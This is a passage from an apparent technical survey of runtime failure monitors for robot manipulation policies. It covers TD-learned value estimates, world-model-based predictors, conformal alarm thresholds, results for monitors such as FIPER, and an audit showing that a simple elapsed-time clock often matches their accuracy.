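$$V(h_t) \leftarrow V(h_t) + \alpha\,[V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)] \;\; (t < T), \qquad V(h_T) \leftarrow V(h_T) + \alpha\,[y - V(h_T)].$$

Suppose a robot reaches for a cup, grasps it and drops it while lifting. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimates change as follows:

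| Step | Before | After one TD update | After two TD updates | After one Monte Carlo update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Grasp | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Lift | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

The first TD update lowers only the value of the lift, and the second passes some of that drop back to the grasp. Rollouts in which similar grasps succeed raise the grasp's value again. With enough data, both methods approach the same probabilities. TD learning often needs fewer rollouts because it pools outcomes from rollouts that pass through similar states, but it also spreads errors in later value estimates back to earlier states.

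### Asking for help at a door

ThriftyDAgger had already used a value estimate as its risk score. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (*Asking for Help*, 2023) tested the idea on a much larger scale, with mobile robots opening latched doors in office buildings. They added a value output to a behavior-cloned policy and trained it on demonstrations and several thousand labelled policy rollouts. They used the Monte Carlo target $\gamma^{d} r$, where $r$ is +1 for success and −1 for failure, $d$ is the distance to the end of the rollout, and the discount $\gamma$ is below 1.

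On more than 2,000 real rollouts, the monitor caught 81 percent of failures, and 86 percent of its help requests came in rollouts that failed. A classifier that gave every frame its rollout's label scored 74 and 73 percent on the same measures. These figures and the monitor's 89 percent accuracy imply that about a third of the rollouts failed and that the false-alarm rate was about 7 percent. At these rates, about a third of the requests would be unnecessary for a policy that fails 15 percent of the time, as the team's deployed one did. The results are also slightly optimistic because the team chose the alarm threshold on the same rollouts.

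In one example, the value dropped as the robot's elbow was about to hit the door frame, and the robot stopped in time. But discounting limits how early such a warning can come. The robot asked for help after the value had stayed below −0.15 for two seconds, or 20 frames. If $\gamma$ were 0.95 per frame, the value would fall below −0.15 only in the last 3.7 seconds, even if failure were certain, so the robot would ask for help at most 1.7 seconds before the end.

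### Temporal-difference calibration for VLAs

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* applies TD learning to VLAs without a discount. One experiment keeps SAFE's recurrent network and its input, the policy's internal activations, but replaces the cross-entropy loss with the TD loss. The table gives results on new tasks, averaged over 21 task splits. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted success probability, so lower is better.

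| Policy and tasks | Brier, cross-entropy | Brier, TD | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

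TD learning improved the probabilities in five of the six settings. On the Franka arm, where half of the rollouts failed, a monitor that always predicted a 50 percent chance of success would score 0.25, better than the cross-entropy version. TD learning was less consistent at ranking failures above successes, with AUROC rising substantially in two settings and falling in three. When the team applied the same change to SAFE's two-layer network, AUROC fell in all six. A well-calibrated probability is useful for deciding whether to continue, but TD learning doesn't reliably make failures easier to detect.

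A network trained on OpenVLA's token probabilities alone reached an AUROC of 0.73 on new LIBERO tasks, while simple averages of these probabilities barely predict failure. Training with cross-entropy instead gave 0.72, so learning from outcomes mattered much more than the choice of update. The predictor trained on LIBERO didn't transfer to the WidowX arm, where its AUROC was 0.54.

### Two ways to use a world model

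Many monitors predict embeddings instead of images. If $z_t$ is the current embedding and $A_t$ the planned chunk of $H$ actions, the world model $f$ predicts $\hat{z}_{t+H} = f(z_t, A_t)$. A monitor can use this prediction to compute either of two scores:

$$s_{\text{imagined}} = c(\hat{z}_{t+H}), \qquad s_{\text{error}} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+H} - z_{t+H} \rVert.$$

The first passes the imagined outcome to a failure classifier $c$ and is available before the robot moves. The second compares the prediction with the new observation, so it is available only after that observation arrives. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes several runtime verifiers that make this comparison.

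Suppose the robot is about to close its gripper beside a cup. An accurate world model predicts an empty gripper, so the classifier can raise an alarm before the attempt. The prediction error stays low because the prediction was correct. A model trained only on successes would predict a held cup instead, and the error would rise once the gripper had closed on nothing. If the grasp is good but the cup is unusually slippery, the predicted outcome looks fine, and only the prediction error can reveal the problem, after the cup has started to slip.

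The reliability of imagined outcomes depends on the world model that generates them. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that a model can reproduce a policy's success rate without reproducing the types of failure, the stages at which they occur or the conditions that cause them. *GreenWAM* (2026) shows a similar weakness in a policy that predicts video along with its actions. The predicted video correctly showed the policy putting blocks in the wrong order in a familiar scene, but it did not match what happened in a failed rollout with a randomized scene.

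### Classifying imagined outcomes

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass et al., 2023) presents a monitor that simulates both the robot's future actions and their results. At each step, it generates 200 possible 10-step futures by alternating between the policy and a world model. It requests human supervision if these futures are far from the demonstrations, or if a classifier repeatedly predicts failure. The classifier was trained on the moments just before people intervened, so it needed no completed failures.

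After three rounds of deployment and retraining, the new method succeeded with human help 92.5 percent of the time at packing coffee pods on a real robot, compared with 57.5 percent for ThriftyDAgger. On a gear-assembly task, the rates were 82.9 and 70.0 percent. The team kept the number of interventions similar and attributed part of the difference to ThriftyDAgger's value estimate, which rose as the task progressed, so a fixed threshold gave false alarms early and missed failures late. The benefit of looking ahead is uncertain because a person watched every rollout in the new method's first round and the team didn't test the monitor without its simulated futures.

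*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger world model, built on an encoder pretrained on internet video. For each plan, the model predicts the embedding that should follow the proposed actions. A Transformer, trained only on whether each rollout succeeded, turns the predictions so far into a failure score. Balanced accuracy was 0.94 on LIBERO-10, against 0.88 for the best alternative, and 0.78 against 0.64 on household tasks averaging more than 8,500 steps. The AUROC differences were smaller, with Foresight slightly behind on LIBERO-10 (0.89 against 0.91) and ahead on the household tasks (0.76 against 0.72). The AUROCs are probably the fairer comparison, because the researchers chose each method's threshold setting to maximize balanced accuracy.

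These measures combine detection and false alarms, and they don't show when the alarms came. In one example, the alarm came before the rollout ended, but the robot had failed partway through by dropping a book. On real robots, AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 with the Transformer, but only from 0.50 to 0.59 when the detector scored each prediction separately, so much of the evidence is in the sequence of predictions. Each call takes about 183 milliseconds.

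ReAP, the monitor of Liu, Qing and colleagues, allows a more direct test of looking ahead, because both of its parts use the same classifier, one on the current image and the other on the predicted embedding. The mean detection times below count a missed failure as 1:

| Policy and tasks | Current image | Imagined outcome | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
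| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Using imagined outcomes made the alarms earlier by at most 4 percent of the rollout, with almost the same balanced accuracy. Detection is earlier partly because the system raises an alarm as soon as either part does, so its alarm can't come later than that of either part alone. The predictor looks only ten actions ahead, or one for OpenVLA, so it is unlikely to detect a distant failure.

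The proposed actions contribute to the predictor's accuracy. When the team gave OpenVLA's predictor actions from a different rollout of the same task, balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. But the error in the predicted embedding rose by only 7 percent, which suggests that the predictor may use the actions mainly as direct evidence of trouble. The predictor also needed direct training on failure labels. A version trained only to match future embeddings had a balanced time-weighted accuracy of 0.49, while a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. Like TWA, this measure gives less credit for later alarms.

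### Comparing predictions with results in surgery

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to evaluate what has already happened. Its detector, FoMo-FD, learns from successful demonstrations which embeddings normally follow four recent images and the next four commanded actions. When the new image arrives, the detector runs the flow backward and uses the squared length of the resulting noise vector as its score. logpZO computes its score the same way, but FoMo-FD's flow also depends on the preceding images and actions.

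Running the flow backward accounts for how much successful outcomes normally vary. A deviation of 1 unit is ordinary if their standard deviation is 2, and alarming if it is 0.1. If the outcomes are normally distributed, the scores would be 0.25 and 100, whereas the plain prediction error is 1 in both cases.

The team tested the detector on simulated needle pickup and ring placement, and on a real surgical robot that retracted synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt. The test set had 320 failures and 80 successes, and 19 successful rollouts per task set the threshold. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the results were:

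| Score | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD without the actions | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Distance from one predicted outcome | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Spread of the predicted outcomes | 4.1% | 0% |

Three of these detectors used the same trained world model, so the large differences in their results came from the choice of score. The camera also mattered. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD caught 98.7 percent of the 230 failures that the team induced, for example by moving the needle or forcing the gripper open, and 87.8 percent of those that occurred naturally. With a fixed view of the workspace, it caught only 46.2 percent of failures.

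Alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure onset. The delay was 0.07 seconds for simulated blood on the lens and 3.44 seconds for a needle that started in an unfamiliar position. The team counted only alarms at or after the onset as detections, so these results measure how quickly the detector recognizes a failure, not how well it predicts one. A one-second delay may be acceptable after a missed grasp, but it is too long if the instrument is already tearing tissue.

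### Disagreement among world models

A monitor that relies on imagined outcomes needs a way to detect errors in the world model. Several planning methods use disagreement among an ensemble of world models, just as policy monitors compare several cloned policies. Khan and Šiljak, whose predictors disagreed less when the floor became slippery, also measured how well disagreement tracks prediction error under normal conditions. Its rank correlation with the error in the block's position was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead but only 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined rollout, so the signal is weaker for the long predictions that would give the earliest warning.

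An imagined rollout starts from the current image and then uses only the model's own predictions. If the floor becomes slippery later, the model's input doesn't change, so neither does the disagreement. New images don't necessarily raise it. When Khan and Šiljak unexpectedly shoved the block, disagreement was unchanged at that step and 26 percent below normal two steps later, with the moved block in full view. They tested a single task, and each of their predictors had only about 5 percent of the published model's training steps, so better-trained predictors might give different alarm rates.

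The difference between the predicted and observed embeddings doubled on the slippery floor and rose fivefold at the shove, but by then the block had already moved.

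## Setting thresholds and combining scores into an alarm

The threshold that turns a failure score into an alarm largely determines how many failures a monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. Most teams set it with conformal prediction, which ranks the scores of successful rollouts.

### A threshold from past successes

A monitor can set its threshold by recording the highest score in each of 19 successful rollouts and using the largest of these. If a twentieth rollout succeeds under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 (5 percent) chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. This holds for any distribution of the scores, provided there are no ties.

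For $M$ calibration successes and a target false-alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the $M$ highest scores, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

With 10 successes and a 5 percent target, $k$ is 10.45 rounded up to 11, but there are only ten scores. Even setting the threshold at the highest score gives a false-alarm rate of 1/11, or 9.1 percent, so only a monitor that never raises an alarm is sure to meet the target.

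Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, give the exact rate that the rule achieves, $\lfloor (M+1)\delta \rfloor / (M+1)$. For a 5 percent target:

| Calibration successes | Threshold | Expected false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None (the highest score gives 9.1%) | Target out of reach |
| 19 | Highest score | 5.0% |
| 30 | Highest score | 3.2% |
| 50 | Second-highest score | 3.9% |
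| 100 | Fifth-highest score | 5.0% |

Many robot experiments fall short of these numbers. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5 percent in all their tests of FAIL-Detect, but five of their eight real-robot configurations had only 12 to 18 successes for this step. Römer, Kobras and colleagues averaged their results over ten targets from 1 to 10 percent, but they had only 10 successes for each real task, so the rule gives a usable threshold only for the 10 percent target.

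Some teams also leave out the "+1" for the new rollout. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues used the plain 90 percent quantile of the calibration scores for velocity-field disagreement. If that quantile is the ninth of ten ordered scores, the expected false-alarm rate is 2/11, or 18 percent, instead of the intended 10 percent.

### What the guarantee covers

The guaranteed rate is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. About one in seven sets of 19 successes gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10 percent, compared with fewer than one in a hundred sets of 199.

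The guarantee also requires the new rollouts to resemble the calibration rollouts. Formally, they must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new rollouts is equally probable. Moving the camera, introducing a new object or retraining the policy can break this condition, as some of Xu and colleagues' changed scenes did. New tasks can break it too. The VLA-TuG detector met its false-alarm target on its training tasks but exceeded it on unseen ones. *SAFE* sets its thresholds on seen tasks and applies them to unseen ones, which *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes as standard practice because rollouts of unseen tasks aren't available for calibration.

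Conformal prediction does not guarantee that a monitor will catch failures. A monitor that scored each rollout with a random number would meet a 5 percent false-alarm target but catch only 5 percent of failures.

When the score is good, a threshold set without failure data may perform almost as well as the best one chosen in hindsight. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks the objects in a scene and compares their paths with those in demonstrations. On two datasets, the best threshold in hindsight gave Matthews correlation coefficients of 0.75 and 0.72, and the conformal threshold, set without failure data, gave 0.68 and 0.64. The coefficient is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for chance. The team calls the false-alarm level approximate because they used the uncorrected quantile.

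### A threshold that changes during the rollout

Many scores rise at predictable moments, such as during a grasp. A constant threshold has to be high enough for those moments, so it can miss an unusual score at a quieter one. FAIL-Detect and one version of FIPER, the combined monitor of Römer, Kobras and colleagues, use a band that follows the usual course of the score:

1. Divide the successful rollouts into two groups. Use the first group to compute the mean score $\mu_t$ at each step and a scale $s(t)$ for the usual deviation.
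2. For each rollout in the second group, find its largest scaled deviation, $R_j = \max_t\,(\text{score}_t - \mu_t)/s(t)$.
3. Choose $h$ from the ranked values of $R_j$, as for a constant threshold.
4. Raise an alarm when the score exceeds $\mu_t + h\,s(t)$.

FAIL-Detect uses either a constant for $s(t)$ or the largest deviation at step $t$ in the first group, leaving out the most extreme rollouts. With $h = 2$, a rollout with four plans might have this band:

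| Plan | Mean score | Usual deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 (grasp) | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |

The scores 1, 2, 5, 4 trigger an alarm at the fourth plan. A constant threshold of 9 would miss it.

Step 2 takes the maximum over the whole rollout because every step is another chance for a false alarm. If each of ten steps had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 40 percent of successful rollouts would trigger one. Diquigiovanni and colleagues simulated this problem by building bands from samples of 18 curves, aiming to contain 90 percent of new curves from start to finish. Bands built from separate quantiles at each point contained 41 percent in one scenario and 5 percent in another, while their own bands contained 90 to 91 percent.

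The guarantee holds only if the mean and scale come from different rollouts than the final quantile. Zhang and colleagues' Foresight monitor computes all three from the same calibration rollouts. Because the mean includes those rollouts, a new success tends to lie farther from it than they do. With ten rollouts, the typical deviation at a given step is about 11 percent larger for a new success than for a calibration rollout. The difference shrinks as the calibration set grows.

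A band can raise alarms much earlier. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a band, the average alarm came earlier in all eight simulated settings. In the familiar peg task, the average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119, while successful rollouts took 151 steps on average. Accuracy, weighted to count failures more when they are rare, rose in five settings and fell in three.

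The disadvantage of a time-varying band is that it assumes successful rollouts follow a similar schedule. If the robot needs a second attempt to grasp an object, the detector compares every later score with the threshold for a later stage of the task than the robot has reached. Römer, Kobras and colleagues suggest a constant threshold for tasks with several possible schedules. They also note that a band is hard to calibrate for late steps, because few successful rollouts last that long.

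### One score, a sliding window or a running sum

Before applying a threshold, a monitor can sum the scores from several consecutive plans to reduce the effect of noise. If a developing failure raises the score by $d$ at every plan, the sum over $w$ plans rises by $wd$, while independent noise grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{w}$. A window of 25 plans therefore makes the rise five times as large relative to the noise, but the full rise appears only after 25 plans.

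Römer, Kobras and colleagues compared windows of 1, 5 and 15 plans for logpZO and FIPER. Longer windows produced far fewer false alarms than single scores and delayed detection only slightly. This comparison used a separate threshold for each time step, which is especially vulnerable to isolated spikes. Single scores can do better with a constant threshold calibrated on whole rollouts, and a window of one plan with a constant threshold was the best setting for random network distillation on its own.

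In another comparison, the team tested windows of 5, 15 and 25 plans against a running sum over the whole rollout, this time with a constant threshold. The running sum sometimes improved accuracy, but its alarms came very late, partly because the threshold was constant. If every success scores 1 per plan and ends after ten plans, the threshold is 10. A failing rollout that scores 1.5 per plan crosses it only at the seventh plan. A failing rollout that scores 1 per plan, like a success, crosses it at the eleventh plan only because it is still running.

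A threshold that rises with elapsed time removes much of this delay. At the second plan, for example, it could compare the failing rollout's total of 3 with the usual total of 2. FIPER's best setting sums scores over sliding windows of 25 and 50 plans, but the longest chair-pushing rollout has only 22 plans and the longest PushT rollout has 38. Both windows are therefore running sums over the whole rollout in the chair task, as is the longer one in PushT.

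The right window also depends on how harmful a late alarm would be. Römer, Kobras and colleagues would accept more false alarms in surgery than in a warehouse, where a misplaced object does little harm and a person has to check every alarm.

### FIPER's results on five tasks

FIPER raises an alarm when two windowed scores both exceed their thresholds for the same plan. One score comes from random network distillation on the policy's embeddings, and the other from action-chunk entropy (ACE). Requiring both is meant to avoid alarms for unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle and for brief uncertainty in familiar scenes.

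The team compared it with PCA-kmeans, logpZO, STAC and RND-A, a version of random network distillation that scores the planned actions. The test sets contained 400 rollouts for block sorting, 800 for block stacking, 300 for PushT, and 20 each for the real rope and chair tasks. The task columns show timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), and the last three columns are averages over the five tasks.

| Monitor | Sorting | Stacking | PushT | Rope | Chair | TWA | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
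|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| logpZO | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| RND-A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| STAC | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Random network distillation | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| ACE | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
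| FIPER | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

FIPER has the best average accuracy and TWA, and it raises alarms earlier than every baseline except PCA-kmeans, which flags almost everything. But it has the highest TWA on only one task, chair pushing. On each of the three simulated tasks, which have far more test rollouts, some other monitor does slightly better, and FIPER performs nearly the same as ACE alone. The second score helps mainly in the chair task, where it raises the share of successes left unflagged from 60 to 93 percent. That test set has about 13 successes, so the improvement is roughly four rollouts.

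Choosing each monitor's window length and threshold type on the test tasks may also favor FIPER. With 50 window lengths and three threshold types, a monitor with one score has 150 possible settings. FIPER has a window for each score, so a full search would cover 7,500. The results therefore suggest that combining scores is promising, but they don't establish that FIPER would beat ACE on a new task.

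### Requiring both warnings or accepting either

Römer, Kobras and colleagues also tested a version of FIPER that raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. They tried both rules with three types of threshold:

| Rule | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy | TWA | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Band | 72% | 16% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
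| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Both | Separate at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Either | Band | 98% | 82% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Either | Separate at each step | 100% | 95% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

FIPER's main results come from the third row, whose threshold has no guarantee. The appendix defines this threshold as the mean score at each step plus a multiple of the standard deviation, about 1.64 for a 5 percent false-alarm target. It doesn't account for the repeated chances of a false alarm over a rollout. The band, which the guarantee covers, has the same balanced accuracy and fewer than half as many false alarms, but it raises alarms later, on average at 0.47 of the maximum rollout length instead of 0.30.

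Even the band and the constant threshold flagged more successful rollouts than the targets of 1 to 10 percent allow. The team attributes this mainly to the altered test scenes. The team also trained random network distillation on the same successful rollouts that it used to set the thresholds, although the guarantee requires separate data. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new rollouts, so the resulting threshold is probably too low. If the alarm requires both warnings, however, a valid threshold for either score is enough to bound the combined false-alarm rate. ACE has no network to train, so reusing the data should weaken the combined guarantee less than the one for random network distillation alone.

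If each score has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, raising an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds gives a combined rate of at most 5 percent, while accepting either score can give up to 10 percent. To guarantee 5 percent with the "either" rule, a team could set each threshold for 2.5 percent, which takes at least 39 calibration successes. Comparing the rules with the same target for each score therefore puts the "either" rule at a disadvantage. The results in the table still favor requiring both. With separate thresholds at each step, that rule caught almost as many failures as the best "either" version and raised far fewer false alarms, though its alarms came later.

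If the alarm requires both warnings, one uninformative score can block it. A policy that is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar scene may trigger only the novelty score, and one that is uncertain in a familiar scene may trigger only ACE. Rolland and colleagues call the rule brittle, although they didn't test FIPER. Römer, Kobras and colleagues recommend raising the alarm on either warning when a missed failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

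## Whether failure scores beat a simple clock

In most tests of runtime monitors, a rollout stops when the robot succeeds and otherwise continues to the time limit. Failed rollouts are therefore longer, and a clock that raises an alarm after a fixed number of steps can often identify them without any sensor data. In the real chair-pushing rollouts that Agia and colleagues released, successes ended between steps 12 and 24 and failures between steps 40 and 84, so an alarm at step 30 would catch every failure with no false alarms.

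A monitor may legitimately use elapsed time, which is always available to the robot. But the operator has it too, and a timer is easy to add. If a score computed from images or actions predicts failure no better than elapsed time does, its accuracy isn't evidence that the images or actions helped.

Length also inflates scores that don't count steps. Suppose a monitor outputs a random number at every plan, and a rollout's score is the highest of them. If successes last 13 plans and failures 28, the highest of the 41 numbers from one success and one failure belongs to the failure with probability 28/41, so this random monitor has an AUROC of 0.68. Adding up positive scores instead of taking the highest makes the effect stronger.

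### The best score a clock can reach

A clock set to $\tau$ steps flags every rollout that lasts longer than $\tau$. Let $F_S(\tau)$ be the share of successful rollouts that have ended by step $\tau$, and $F_F(\tau)$ the share of failed ones. The clock leaves a share $F_S(\tau)$ of successes unflagged and catches a share $1 - F_F(\tau)$ of failures. In EgoOddball, an audit from November 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues use this to calculate the highest balanced accuracy that any clock can reach:

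$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \max_\tau \big[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)\big]\Big).$$

Suppose five successes last 12, 14, 16, 20 and 28 steps, and five failures last 18, 30, 40, 40 and 40, where 40 is the limit:

| Clock setting | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 steps | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
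| 28 steps | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 30 steps | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The maximum is 0.90, at 28 steps. Timestep-wise accuracy (TWA) is much lower because the clock raises its alarms 70 percent of the way to the limit, so each detected failure counts for only 0.3.

The ceiling requires only rollout lengths and outcomes, so researchers can calculate it before running any monitor. However, it is based on the best step chosen in hindsight. A calibrated clock is a fairer baseline because its threshold is set from past successes, as in other monitors.

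### A clock in FIPER's own test

Li, Fan and colleagues reran FIPER's official code on its five released tasks. FIPER combines observation novelty with action-chunk entropy. They added a clock as another monitor, using the same calibration rollouts, score windows, threshold types and method of choosing settings. Their FIPER results were within 0.05 of the published ones on every task.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Ceiling | TWA, FIPER | TWA, clock | TWA ceiling |
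|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.759 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.520 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.992 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.646 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.570 |
| Rope | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. The differences on sorting and PushT are larger than chance would explain, but the rope and chair tests have only 20 rollouts each. On PushT, where every failure ran to the 38-step limit, both monitors caught nearly all failures, but the clock wrongly flagged 6 percent of successes, compared with 56 percent for FIPER.

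The clock never raised an alarm on stacking because its settings, which had to be the same for all five tasks, put the threshold beyond the end of every stacking rollout. A simpler clock that raises an alarm once 95 percent of the calibration successes would have finished catches 99 percent of the stacking failures and flags 3.5 percent of the successes. Over the five tasks, its average balanced accuracy is 0.89, compared with 0.78 for FIPER.

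FIPER does better on TWA. The calibrated clock never scored significantly higher on any task, and it was clearly worse on stacking and rope folding. Most of FIPER's correct alarms also came before the simpler clock's alarm time, with 79 percent doing so on PushT and 97 percent on stacking. The chair task was the exception, with 70 percent coming later. FIPER therefore does more than track elapsed time, but it also raises many false alarms.

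TWA does not fully prevent a simple clock from scoring well. On stacking and PushT, the best clock chosen in hindsight has a higher TWA than FIPER. The stacking calculation penalizes late alarms somewhat too lightly because it divides by a limit of 120 steps, though no test rollout lasted more than 100.

### Other released rollouts

The same audit calculated the ceiling for 25 sets of released rollouts: five from FIPER, 17 from Sentinel and three from *SAFE*. The ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 sets. In the other four, most successful rollouts also ran to the limit. For example, every rollout in *SAFE*'s set from a real WidowX arm lasts 50 steps, so the ceiling is 0.50. The flaw therefore comes from how researchers record and score rollouts, and it can affect any monitor tested on them.

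Sentinel's consistency score, STAC, is especially exposed because it adds up the differences between successive plans over the whole rollout. The auditors gave the clock the same alarm rule. Balanced accuracies on the rollouts with usable scores were:

| Rollouts | Clock | STAC variants | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chair task | 0.90 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.95 (GPT-4o) |
| Simulated PushT, ten settings | 0.89–1.00 | 0.57–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 (Mahalanobis distance) |

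No version of STAC and no vision-language model was reliably better than the clock in any set. GPT-4o's lead on the chair task was one rollout in 20.

### Changing only the stopping rule

These audits reuse old data, in which length could be correlated with other differences between successes and failures. To isolate the effect of the stopping rule, Li, Fan and colleagues ran a frozen GR00T N1.7 policy for 816 new rollouts on four simulated tasks, all to a fixed length. A clock can't separate rollouts of equal length, so its balanced accuracy was 0.500. When they cut the same rollouts off at the moment of success, the clock's balanced accuracy rose to 0.965 (95 percent interval 0.946 to 0.981).

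The auditors point out that this result is almost guaranteed. Every failure runs to the time limit, and the threshold comes from the lengths of successful runs, so the clock must work if successes usually end early. But the robot's behavior was the same for both scores, so the size of the effect is hard to attribute to anything other than timing.

A score measuring how far each image was from images of earlier successes still had some predictive value on these rollouts when length had none. When rollouts stopped at success, the score's AUROC was 0.905, compared with 1.000 for length alone. Length can't distinguish between rollouts that are still running at the same point, but among those still running a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to the limit, the score's AUROC was 0.73, 0.76 and 0.68.

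The robot's own state and actions may already contain most of that information. In a separate test with 1,248 rollouts of two tasks, the team trained one classifier on the robot's state and past actions and another that also received the image distance. After 15 of the 60 steps, the AUROC was 0.772 without the image distance and 0.775 with it. The gain of 0.0035 is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is below the 0.02 that the team had set before the test as the smallest useful gain. Adding the image distance helped slightly on one task and hurt slightly on the other.

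Cameras may still be useful for monitoring, because the image feature here was a single number from a general-purpose encoder, and the actions came from a policy that had seen the images. The score of 0.772 is more encouraging, since a clock scores 0.5 on the same comparison. Something in the first quarter of a rollout predicts the outcome, though this may be partly because some of the 24 starting layouts per task are harder than others.

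### The same flaw on LIBERO-Spatial

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) also came across the problem while studying how VLAs respond to reworded instructions. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, they ran OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs action chunks, on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated bowl-placing tasks. Successful episodes took a median of 13 plans, and failed ones took 28. The number of plans alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000.

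The team built a failure score from paraphrases of the instruction. Each time the policy plans, the monitor gives it the original instruction and three rewordings, then measures the average distance between the four action chunks it produces. The robot executes only the chunk for the original instruction. For comparison, the team computed three other scores on the same rollouts. One used small changes to the images, another used noise added to the network's activations, and the third used the change between successive plans.

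They tested the scores on 500 standard rollouts and on 500 in which an extra mug stood in the scene as a distraction. The AUROCs were:

| Score | Standard, whole rollout | Standard, first five plans | Extra mug, first five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Paraphrase disagreement | 0.836 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
| Altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 | 0.512 |
| Noisy activations | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.509 |
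| Change between plans | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.524 |

Two scores that looked perfect over whole rollouts were indistinguishable from chance over the first five plans. The standard test had only 14 failures, so it could have missed a moderate early signal. The test with the mug had 51 failures, and paraphrase disagreement was the only score clearly above chance there.

At each of the first seven plans, its AUROC among the rollouts still running was between 0.598 and 0.620, which is a weak signal. Over the first five plans, a threshold low enough to catch 80 percent of failures would also flag 68 percent of successes. But the score is available from the first plan, when nearly all of the task remains. The other scores became informative from about the eighth plan, and by the twelfth, noisy activations and the change between plans had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79. By then, about half of the successful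 rollouts had finished or were about to.

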